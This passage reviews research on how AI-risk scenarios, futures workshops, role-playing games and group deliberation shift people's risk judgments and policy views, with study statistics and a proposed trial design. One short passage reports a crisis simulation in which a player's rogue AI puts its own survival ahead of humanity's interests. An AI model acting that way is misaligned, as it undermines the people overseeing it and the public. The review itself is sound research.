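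Participants first answered questions about their lives. The program, which runs on a language model, used their answers to write the opening of a story in which the event begins to affect them. In the science experiment's story, they learned that they would have to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the program suggested a few words, which they could accept or ignore. Across both experiments, they accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions.

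Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned other people to two comparison groups. One group read a story experts had written on the same subject. The other, an active control group, used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The science experiment had 1,007 participants, and the satellite experiment had 894.

Everyone then answered questions about policy and about psychological closeness, which is how near and personally relevant a risk feels. The table shows how many standard deviations higher people who wrote about themselves scored than each comparison group.

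| Measure and topic | Compared with the expert-written story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy attitudes, satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average person who wrote their own story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert story. For an effect of 0.54, the figure is about 71%.

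Subtracting one column from the other gives the effect of the expert story compared with unrelated writing. The story raised closeness by 0.44 in the science experiment and 0.52 in the satellite one, but changed policy attitudes by only −0.06 and 0.13. So an ordinary written scenario, like one a facilitator might hand out, already makes a risk feel much closer, but it may do very little to change people's policy views.

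The closeness result is solid but slightly weaker than it looks. One of the two questions in the science experiment asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally, and participants had just spent six minutes imagining that. The expert story was also hopeful, about a new treatment curing a girl's cancer, while the participants' own stories were about delayed care. In the satellite experiment, both stories described an attack, which makes the comparison fairer, and the effect was almost the same.

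Policy attitudes moved much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the differences in people's attitudes to it. Among people who knew little about science funding, policy attitudes rose by 0.32 relative to the expert story, while those of better-informed people hardly moved. But the researchers also changed the attitude questions between experiments. The science questions covered how much people had benefited from American science and what share of federal spending should go to health research. The satellite questions covered the issue's importance, spending on it, and willingness to vote against politicians who would cut that spending. The researchers found less support for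 other explanations, but they didn't vary how settled people's views were.

Public opinion on AI could resemble either case. AI is constantly in the news, so general attitudes to it may be hard to shift. Far fewer people will have considered whether a company should need an outside test before releasing an AI agent, so a personal scenario might have more influence on their views about that.

Participants' comments show some of the method's risks. Many said the satellite story made them notice how much they relied on satellites, for instance to pay by card. Others rejected the details. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave for why the science exercise worked, and also for why it didn't. This complicates the conjunction fallacy, because extra detail can also give people something specific to disbelieve. Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament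 that they thought less about science funding as a policy.

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the task. They didn't ask how likely the events were, so the experiments don't show whether a risk that feels closer also seems more likely.

### Headlines and essays about AI catastrophe

Some critics worry that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

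Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That rise was a smaller share of the scale and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. This result is the best evidence for the distraction theory. But in the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

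The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so someone could give a high rating because they thought AI was able to cause a disaster, without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that this question mixed different judgments, and they added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The consistent effect they report is on capability ratings. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says the catastrophe texts amplify fears, but a higher capability rating isn't a measure of fear. Some of the experiments also asked about AI policies and a petition, but the main article doesn't report how the headlines affected those answers.

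Headlines are a very weak form of scenario. People read them quickly and don't have to imagine anything. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used longer texts and a more knowledgeable audience. He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages:

- computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might not do what people want
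- an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, with no mention of human extinction, which served as the baseline

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the vivid account had about the same effect as the baseline. They rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing.

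Field thinks that experts have coherent worldviews that a short text can't easily disturb. He may be right. His explanation would fit the finding that the most confident transport experts changed their judgments least, and Kestin and Soares's finding that no self-described expert raised their estimate at the Harvard talk on AI extinction. But only 87 people reached the later questions, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an invented figure), the 95% margin of error for a comparison between two texts would be about half a point, so the study could easily miss an effect as large as the one in the Zurich experiments.

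Some experts objected to the reasoning in what they had read. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said the author had naively extended a trend line. A vivid scenario may persuade such readers less than a dry argument would.

### Feeling, likelihood and support for policy

A useful experiment would have the same people report how they felt, how likely they thought the imagined future was and what they wanted done. There doesn't seem to be one on AI, but Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, ran one on climate change with 1,654 American parents. Everyone learned about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. The control group read a factual report. The others read AI-written letters presented as coming from a stranger or from their own child in the future, and the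 program personalized the child's letters with details such as name and age.

Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies. The child's letter raised the share of parents who donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity by an estimated 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −2 to 10. In exploratory analyses, the letters made the good future seem less likely. So a story can change people's feelings and their estimate of the odds without detectably changing their policy views.

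As planned in advance, the researchers analyzed only parents who had opened both scenarios, which left 659 in the control group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the groups started out equal in size, many more people gave up on the letters than on the report, so drop-out may have biased the comparison.

The gap between feeling a risk and supporting policies to address it matters to AI campaigners as well as researchers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't mobilized the public, partly because people can't connect them to their own lives. The As-If Machine experiments suggest that personal stories can help people make that connection, but the science-funding result and the climate letters suggest that making it often won't be enough to change what they support.

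### Correcting neglect or inflating the risk

Imagining a scenario may make someone's risk estimate more accurate if they had ignored a real danger, but less accurate if they already overestimated it. Researchers can check whether an estimate improved only if they know the actual risk.

*Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of COVID-19 risk. It involved 735 Americans, according to Bates in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. Some participants named people they knew and imagined hosting them for dinner, then having to warn them all after a guest tested positive. Others imagined this happening to a stranger, read an unrelated story about rabbits or did no imagination exercise. Participants then guessed the chance of meeting an infected person in groups of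 various sizes, and the researchers used figures for their county to tell them whether they had guessed too high or too low.

People who had underestimated the risk became more wary of most everyday activities, and people who had overestimated it became less wary. The local figures presumably caused this correction, since a story about an infected dinner guest would not make people worry less. The personal scenario seems to have helped the change last, because it lasted longest in the group that imagined people they knew.

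Carroll's election experiment shows what can happen without such figures. Being assigned to Carter or Ford gave the students no information about the race, yet it affected their predictions. Since the two groups moved apart, at least one must have ended up with a worse estimate than it would have had otherwise. A workshop that uses only disaster scenarios could likewise shift everyone's estimates, but all in the same direction. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their program could make an invented risk feel as personal as a real one.

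There are no statistics on how often AI causes catastrophes, so we can't tell whether a participant who raises their estimate from 10% to 20% after reading a scenario has corrected an oversight or overreacted to a story. Researchers could test this for nearer risks by randomly assigning people to imagine AI agents breaking into a company's systems, read past incident rates, or do both. Participants would then forecast how many such break-ins companies will report over the next six months, and researchers could later check which group's forecasts were closest.

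## Futures workshops and role-playing games about AI

In most of the experiments on individuals, people read or wrote a scenario alone. In a futures workshop, they build one together or act it out, and there is much less evidence on how this affects their judgments. Reports on AI workshops and games mostly describe what participants imagined or how well the facilitators thought the event went. A few exercises on other subjects surveyed participants before and after. No AI workshop or game seems to have published a comparison with a control group.

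A facilitator's impression is useful mainly for deciding what to measure. A participant's own report shows that at least one person felt a change. Surveys taken before and after a workshop or game are stronger evidence, especially with a control group.

### Workshops that collect ideas

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues turned the steps of a futures workshop into an online survey, which 295 Americans filled in alone in about 25 minutes. Participants read about two imaginary products. Tech-X resembled current chatbots and image generators. Tech-X 10, set five to ten years in the future, had expert-level knowledge and could connect to the internet and other devices.

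People first said whether each product should exist. They then listed tasks it could do and picked the one they thought it would change most drastically. They described the benefits of this use, the harm if someone misused it and the harm if it worked badly. Next, they described what people would lose and gain if nobody ever developed it. Finally, they said whether developers should go ahead.

About 83% said yes, but Mun and colleagues asked this question only once, so their survey can't show whether imagining the harms changed anyone's answer. The closest earlier question was whether Tech-X should exist at all, and 86% said yes to that. The three-point difference doesn't show that support fell, because someone can welcome a technology and still reject one use of it.

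Based on the published percentages, about 51 of the 295 people rejected their chosen use. Of these, 28 had already rejected Tech-X and 23 had accepted it. Another 13 had rejected Tech-X but approved their chosen use, so about 36 people gave different answers to the two questions. Some may have changed their minds between the two questions, and others may just have picked an unusually worrying or appealing use.

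The survey also shows that the harms people mention most often aren't necessarily the ones they consider worst. When asked about misuse, 32.5% of respondents described economic harm and 16.9% physical harm, but they rated the physical harm as more severe (6.7 versus 5.4 on an eight-point scale). About 6% mentioned human extinction. A workshop that ranks risks by how many people mention them could therefore get the order of severity wrong.

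The best predictor of people's verdicts was how bad they thought it would be to go without the AI application, with a regression coefficient of 0.27. The benefits of having it had a coefficient of 0.16, and neither type of harm from developing it was a statistically significant predictor. Mun and colleagues conclude that asking about a future without an application gives deeper insight into people's opinions. But the gap between 0.27 and 0.16 is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap is wider (0.41 against 0.17) when the verdicts also reflect how confident people were.

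Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that imagining life without an application changes minds. Someone who already wants an AI doctor will naturally say that doing without one would be terrible. Participants also answered the questions about going without just before giving their verdict, which may have increased the influence of those answers on it. Reversing the order for a random half of participants would test whether it had this effect.

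*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the dialogues held in July and August 2024 with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Participants discussed in groups what a desirable future with generative AI would look like in education, public services, or arts and culture. The researchers didn't specify an application, and groups could decide against using the technology.

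The groups' lists of requirements and measures are reasonable evidence of what people want from AI after thinking about it for a day. They can't show whether anyone became more or less worried, because the opening and closing surveys asked about different things. Comparisons between the countries are also weak, since the Japanese workshop was shorter and 23 people make only four or five groups.

### Writing stories in Brussels and Berlin

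*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels that had to decide what principles should govern a hypothetical AI system for sharing out electricity during shortages. The jurors heard evidence from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, ranked values, and debated which of two fictional households should get power first. On the third day, they wrote stories of up to 15 lines about a utopian or dystopian future with the system. An AI image generator supplied the illustrations.

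The jury produced seven principles. For example, the system must not cut off anyone's supply without checking their situation, and people must be able to object. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that the list looks much like the abstract principles experts usually write. They think the stories helped jurors form opinions about what the system must not do, but this is their impression as organizers. They surveyed the jurors before and after, but their article doesn't report how the answers changed.

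The changes would be hard to interpret anyway. The organizers chose 20 people from about 100 volunteers, but only 14 came on the first day, 12 on the second and nine on the third.

The organizers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. One juror objected in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". If writing a dystopian story convinced a juror that the whole idea was dangerous, the juror could only propose another condition on how the system should work. The final list therefore doesn't show how many jurors would have preferred no system.

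At a three-hour workshop in Berlin run by SCRIPTS, a research cluster, three groups of five people developed scenarios for the next ten years of AI. The organizers decided in advance that one group's scenario would be dystopian, another's utopian and the third's ambivalent. Hermann (2026) recounts guiding the utopian group, which had an hour for the task, in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*.

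The group first listed uses of AI they would like to see, such as fairer health care and assistants for dealing with public offices. Then they drew a day in the life of Kai, a teenager in a society where AI stays mostly in the background and helps people learn and take part in public life. Hermann says everyone was enthusiastic. One man told her that he had never thought so positively about the future and that if people can imagine something, they can make it real.

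His remark comes close to describing the availability heuristic, but the published version comes from the facilitator, and it doesn't show how likely he now thought a bad outcome was.

The SCRIPTS format could easily become an experiment if organizers randomly assigned people to a good or bad future and gave everyone the same survey. Fifteen people would be far too few, because a study with five in each group would reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations. With only one group per scenario, researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of that group's members and facilitator.

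### A round of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game that Avin first conceived, has teams compete to develop advanced AI. In the version set out in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck for players, the teams are the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. A round takes about half an hour:

1. Each team looks at the state of the world and chooses two actions, at least one of them public. It can draw on its military strength, its influence, its hacking ability or its budget. A government might draft a law, for instance, while a company hacks a rival. Teams can negotiate with each other.
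2. The team assigns all its AI researchers to basic research or to new products and capabilities. Some discoveries open up others. Early language technology can lead to a product that adds to the team's budget, and to automated propaganda, which adds to its influence.
3. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to settle each action, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. One die succeeds a third of the time. If a single success is enough, three dice succeed about 70% of the time.
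4. The facilitator tells the teams what happened and how it affected the world, including a score for global stability. The next round begins from there.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) write in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, as rivals often must in reality. Each round represents two years, and a session lasts about four hours, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research center where Avin developed the game.

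A team wins if it safely develops a transformative AI technology, or if one of its powers stays well ahead of the others for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

These rules reflect a position on AI risk. Players learn at the start that unsafe AI ends the game for everyone and that the way to win is to get ahead. Those who leave more worried about an AI race may have absorbed the designers' assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly name raising awareness of catastrophic risks as one of the game's two purposes. That is a fair aim for a teaching tool, but it makes the game more like the advocate's talk at Harvard than a balanced briefing.

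#### What the facilitators learned

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games, almost 200 hours of play. A specialist in eliciting expert judgment then asked the facilitators a structured set of questions about what they had seen. They reported that races to develop AI destabilized the game's world and that cooperation between countries was crucial in preventing catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

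The games can't validate fears that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology, although Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presents the project as doing so. The designers made a race part of the rules, so when players race, it shows that the game works as intended. It is more informative that players kept making agreements even though the rules reward getting ahead. It's still unclear how a real government would behave with more at stake than the players had.

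The recurring storylines may partly reflect what the players already expected, since many of them belonged to the AI community. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), most players in at least 10 games worked in AI development or governance, and most players in another 15 were training to do so. Almost half the games took place in Britain, and organizers recruited groups by word of mouth.

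These may be the wrong players for testing whether the game changes minds. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that people already familiar with the arguments changed their estimates least. A group of nurses or shop workers might react much more strongly to the same game, or find its premises absurd.

The organizers have relevant data. CSER said that they survey players before and after the game and that papers on the evaluations would appear "shortly". In February 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still called that work forthcoming, and the results don't seem to have come out since.

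#### Other AI games

Evidence on other AI games is no stronger. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon spent playing a rogue AI. The exercise followed the timeline of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI surpasses the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and each half-hour round covered a few months. A dice roll set the AI's values, and Adler's character would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

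In the title of the account, Adler clearly reports a change, and Adler is the person best placed to notice it. But Adler is an AI researcher who already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so this one player's experience gives little idea of how a typical participant would respond.

RAND, an American research organization, ran an exercise called *Robot Insurgency* four times with different participants. They played senior officials advising the US president on a massive cyberattack whose source the government couldn't identify. Repeating a scenario helps organizers see which recommendations recur and which depend on who takes part, and other workshops could easily do the same. But because participants spoke as officials, the exercise doesn't show whether their own views of AI changed.

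The organizers of an AI megagame (a role-play with many teams) at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences had the impression that playing a part helped people understand opposing viewpoints. They planned to interview the players and analyze how their understanding of AI ethics had changed.

### Games and forums with surveys before and after

The best evidence that a role-playing game can change judgments comes from research on climate change. In World Climate, players act as delegates at UN climate talks and use a computer simulation of the climate. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, led by Juliette Rooney-Varga of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, compares players' answers before and after the game.

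Participants' sense of urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations, their intention to act by 0.28 and their hope by 0.20. People can therefore come to see a problem as more urgent while feeling more hopeful about it, so the organizer of an AI workshop may not have to choose between alarming people and encouraging them.

MIT Sloan's *Climate Change* (2018) makes the effect sound larger. It reports that 81% of players became more motivated to combat climate change, and that motivation rose even among American supporters of free markets. The 81% figure is compatible with a modest average change if most players changed only a little. The game had more than 2,000 players, but the comparison for urgency covers only 858 of them, and all of these results are only before-and-after changes.

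Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), a later report on a related game, draws on more than 1,200 participants, many of whom said they had taken action on climate change because of the game. These self-reports rely on people knowing why they acted, and someone who chose to play a climate game might have acted anyway.

Unlike the organizers of an AI game, World Climate's organizers can also check whether players learned something true, because the simulation rests on well-established physics. The share of players who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33% to 50%. In Intelligence Rising, dice rolls and a facilitator determine what follows from a decision, so a player who leaves more worried may understand AI better or may have had unlucky rolls.

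#### The 2008 forum on human enhancement

The closest earlier case to an AI futures workshop with repeated surveys is the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University held with colleagues at North Carolina State University in March 2008. The format was closer to a citizens' jury than to a futures workshop, but the topic, using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, was still mostly speculative, as the most worrying forms of AI were until recently. The organizers chose 74 people at six sites, who read a 61-page background document, discussed it in local groups and made policy recommendations. Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after the forum.

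NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that the share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 82% beforehand to 66% afterwards. That is a net loss of about 12 of the 74 participants. If 20 people lost this certainty and eight gained it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If 30 lost it and 18 gained it, the figure would be about 11%. Discussion within groups may also have made participants' opinions more alike, which makes the evidence weaker than 74 independent opinions would be.

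The title attributes the change to education, but participants also spent a good deal of time talking to one another, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. It's also unclear which judgment changed. Participants may have come to think the harms were more likely, or they may have become less convinced of the benefits. Michael Cobb, who ran the study with Patrick Hamlett, said that participants became "more worried and cautious about the prospective benefits", which fits either interpretation.

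Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, report that most participants saw the forum as a research project and didn't expect it to have much political effect. People who think they are research subjects may answer more casually than people who think they are advising a government. Participants in an AI workshop might also answer casually if they doubt that anyone will use the results.

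Climate researchers have gone further and compared workshops with a control group. A randomized trial at French universities tested a three-hour workshop, covering 1,845 students in 167 workshops. Support for costly policies such as a beef tax was 7 percentage points higher among students who took part. A short group exercise can therefore change which policies people support. The trial tested the workshop as a whole, so it doesn't show which part caused the change.

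### The trial that nobody has run

To find out what a scenario adds to an AI workshop, researchers could compare four versions of the same afternoon:

| Version | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Briefing on pensions | Scenario about pensions | Discussion of AI |
| Briefing alone | Briefing on AI | Scenario about pensions | Discussion of AI |
| Scenario alone | Briefing on pensions | Scenario about AI | Discussion of AI |
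| Both | Briefing on AI | Scenario about AI | Discussion of AI |

Researchers would recruit all participants before randomly forming groups of eight and randomly assigning each group to a version. Every group would meet for the same length of time and end by discussing the same question about AI, so neither time in a group nor the discussion could explain a difference between versions. Participants would answer the same questions about likelihood, severity, worry and policy before and after the session, alone and out of role.

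The comparison could show whether a briefing changes the effect of a scenario. Suppose worry rises by 0.1 points with neither a briefing nor a scenario, 0.2 with the briefing alone, 0.7 with the scenario alone and 0.4 with both (all invented figures). The scenario would then add 0.6 points without the briefing but only 0.2 with it, so the briefing would have removed most of the scenario's effect. A study of complete workshops would not show this.

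#### How many people it would take

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the rise in hope after World Climate, is a reasonable target. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each version is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula assumes that participants' answers are independent, but people who have spent an afternoon talking to one another can influence each other's answers. If one persuasive person changes the views of a whole group of eight, the researchers learn less than if eight people had changed their views separately. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35. Each version therefore needs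 about 530 people, or 67 groups.

The total depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| What the trial should detect | Groups per version | People in all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.38, like the rise in urgency after World Climate | 19 | 608 |
| A difference of 0.2 | 67 | 2,144 |
| A difference of 0.1 | 265 | 8,480 |
| A scenario effect that differs by 0.2 with and without a briefing | 133 | 4,256 |

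The Intelligence Rising games involved 43 groups in total over four years. One version of this trial would need more groups than that to detect a difference of 0.2. The Brussels jury was a single group. Exercises this small could miss a moderate effect or show a large one by chance.

Researchers could use fewer groups by adjusting for people's answers before the workshop. If those answers correlate at 0.7 with answers afterwards, the adjustment cuts the number of groups needed to detect a 0.2 difference from 67 to about 43. The reduction isn't larger because earlier answers can't account for the similarity that arises during discussion. Researchers could also pool the two versions with the scenario and compare them with the two without it. That would take about 34 groups per version even without the adjustment, but it would estimate only the scenario's average effect, which could mislead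 if the briefing changes that effect.

The trial would need other precautions. Each facilitator should run all four versions, because if one charismatic facilitator ran all the scenario groups, the results might reflect the facilitator. The AI briefing should contain the main facts that appear in the AI scenario. Otherwise, a story in which an agent breaks into a hospital's computers might change people's minds just by telling them that agents can do this. Researchers should also try to survey everyone they assigned, including people who leave early, because groups can shrink fast, as the Brussels jury did.

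If researchers used only one scenario, they couldn't tell whether the results apply to scenarios in general or only to that story. Following the Berlin workshop, they could give half the scenario groups a good future and half a bad one. Having 67 groups per version would let them detect a 0.2 difference between good and bad futures without recruiting anyone else.

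## Whether group discussion polarizes or brings people together

Every version of that trial would end with the same discussion, so the trial couldn't show what the discussion does. Some researchers expect discussion to bring people's views closer, because people hear reasons they hadn't considered. Others expect it to push people toward extremes. Both sides can cite about 30 published studies, partly because the studies measure different things.

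### Spread, gap and order

Polarization can mean that opinions are more spread out after an exercise than before, or that identifiable camps, such as Democrats and Republicans, are further apart. The usual measure of spread is the variance. To calculate it, researchers square each person's distance from the average answer, add up the squares and divide by the number of people minus one. They then compare the results before and after:

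change in variance = (variance after − variance before) ÷ variance before × 100%

The gap between two camps is the difference between their average answers:

gap = average answer in camp A − average answer in camp B

Neither formula follows individuals. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, therefore add a measure of opinion mixing, which is a reshuffling of who holds the higher and lower positions. They take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one with the higher answer before the exercise still has the higher answer afterwards. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), is:

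τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

It is 1 if nobody has changed places and −1 if the order has completely reversed.

Suppose six people rate, from 0 to 10, whether the law should require an outside test before a company releases an AI agent. Three write software and three work in a hospital. The table uses invented figures to show two possible results of their discussion.

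| Person | Before | Result 1: some swap sides | Result 2: all move halfway to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (software) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben (software) | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Carla (software) | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Dev (hospital) | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Eva (hospital) | 8 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Finn (hospital) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Variance | 11.6 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Gap between the camps | 6.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| τ | | 0.47 | 1 |

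In the first result, Ben and Carla now support the test, Dev and Eva have turned against it, and the gap between the two professions has almost disappeared. The variance doesn't show these changes. It stays at 11.6 because the six answers are the same six numbers as before. Of the 15 pairs, 11 are in the same order as before and four have reversed, so τ is (11 − 4) ÷ 15 = 0.47.

In the second result, the variance falls by 75%, and τ stays at 1 because the six people are still in the same order. They may all have seen some merit in the other side's case, or they may all have felt pressure to fit in. None of the three measures would change if all six people moved up by a point, so researchers still need to report the average.

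### Why like-minded groups go to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Going to Extremes* (2009) that people who discuss something in a group usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward. He calls this group polarization. It differs from a wider spread of views or a wider gap between them. If all the members of a group move from ratings of around 7 to around 9, the group has become more extreme, but its members may agree with one another more than before.

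Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied group discussions among 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Groups in Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, separately discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On every subject, the liberals moved further left and the conservatives further right, which widened the gap between the two cities. The study deliberately used like-minded groups, so it can't show how the same people would have responded in mixed ones.

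One explanation for polarization is that like-minded people mostly hear arguments for what they already believe. Suppose six people who favor strict limits on AI agents each know three arguments for the limits and one against, and no two of them know the same argument. By the end of the discussion, each has heard 15 new arguments for the limits and five against. Any of them could reasonably feel more certain, since they have learned a lot and most of it supports their view, but they can't tell how lopsided their sample of arguments is.

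Now suppose that three of the six favor the limits and three oppose them, and that each opponent knows three arguments against the limits and one for them. A supporter hears nine new arguments for the limits and 11 against, so the discussion gives them slightly more reason to soften their position than to harden it.

A second, social explanation is that people want to be good members of the group, so once they find out which way it leans, they go a little further in that direction. This would happen even without new arguments, and the effect would be weaker in a mixed group, which has no obvious leaning.

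Deliberative polls usually assign people to small groups at random, so most groups are mixed, but some are lopsided. If half the population supports a policy, about 29% of random groups of eight will have at least six people on one side. When most of the public agrees, even a representative group is fairly like-minded. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. At that rate, a random group of eight Americans has an 85% chance of including nobody who thinks AI is advancing too slowly. Without a briefing or an expert to argue for faster progress, such a group might drift toward slowing AI down because nobody present could make the opposing case.

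Recruiting by word of mouth is a bigger problem for futures workshops because it can leave out views that a facilitator can't easily supply. Many of the people who played Intelligence Rising, for example, already belonged to the AI community.

### Eighty studies with no clear winner

*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviews 80 published studies of discussions ranging from short classroom sessions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Discussion increased polarization in 29 studies and reduced it in 31. The rest found no effect or had no clear overall result.

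The review tallies studies without pooling their effect sizes, so a small experiment counts as much as a large one, and the near-tie doesn't mean the average effect is zero. The studies also use the word "polarization" for different things. Of the 53 that dealt with people's opinions, 27 examined whether a group moved together toward one extreme, as Sunstein describes. Some of those groups may have become less polarized by the variance formula. Only about a third of the 53 examined whether opinions split into opposing poles.

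Another 24 studies measured how people felt about the other side. Discussion reduced hostility in 13 of them and increased it in six. In the studies of opinions, discussion increased polarization slightly more often than it reduced it. People may therefore come to dislike each other less without disagreeing less.

The results also vary with the way researchers organized the discussion:

| Type of discussion | Studies | Polarization rose | Polarization fell |
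|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face | 51 | 31% | 41% |
| Online | 14 | 43% | 36% |

About 59% of the political science studies found that discussion reduced polarization, compared with 16% of those in social psychology. Political scientists often give their groups a facilitator, a briefing and a varied membership, whereas social psychologists tend to study short discussions without them. The gap fits the idea that mixed, facilitated groups are less likely to polarize, but it can't show that the facilitator makes the difference, because the three features often come together. Researchers in each field may also find it easier to publish the result their colleagues expect. Caluwaerts and colleagues add that a facilitator might convey what the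 organizers hope to see (a demand effect).

The comparison between online and face-to-face discussion is especially weak. Among the 14 online studies, six found more polarization and five found less, a difference of only one study. This matters because the largest deliberative polls on AI took place online.

### Spread and mixing in Meta's forums

Goyal and colleagues applied their measures to two of those online polls. One was Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, in which 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls completed both surveys. The other was a 2022 poll on bullying, harassment and moderation in the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds. It had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls from 32 countries. In both, people rated proposals from 0 to 10.

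| Measure | Chatbots, participants | Chatbots, controls | Metaverse, participants | Metaverse, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which variance fell | 40 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 43 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| Median change in variance | −9.3% | −5.8% | −4.0% | −6.8% |
| Median τ | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.296 |

Variance fell on 40 of 44 questions in the chatbot forum, but this isn't strong evidence that deliberation brings people together, because variance also fell on nearly every question in the control group, whose members had only filled in the survey twice. Goyal and colleagues attribute the control group's fall to panel conditioning.

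Participants converged somewhat more than the controls. Their variance fell by more than 10% on 20 questions, compared with six among the controls. But the median difference between the groups, compared question by question, was only 1.7 percentage points. Even the full 9.3% drop in variance is small. It would reduce a standard deviation of 3 points before the forum (an invented figure) to about 2.86 afterwards.

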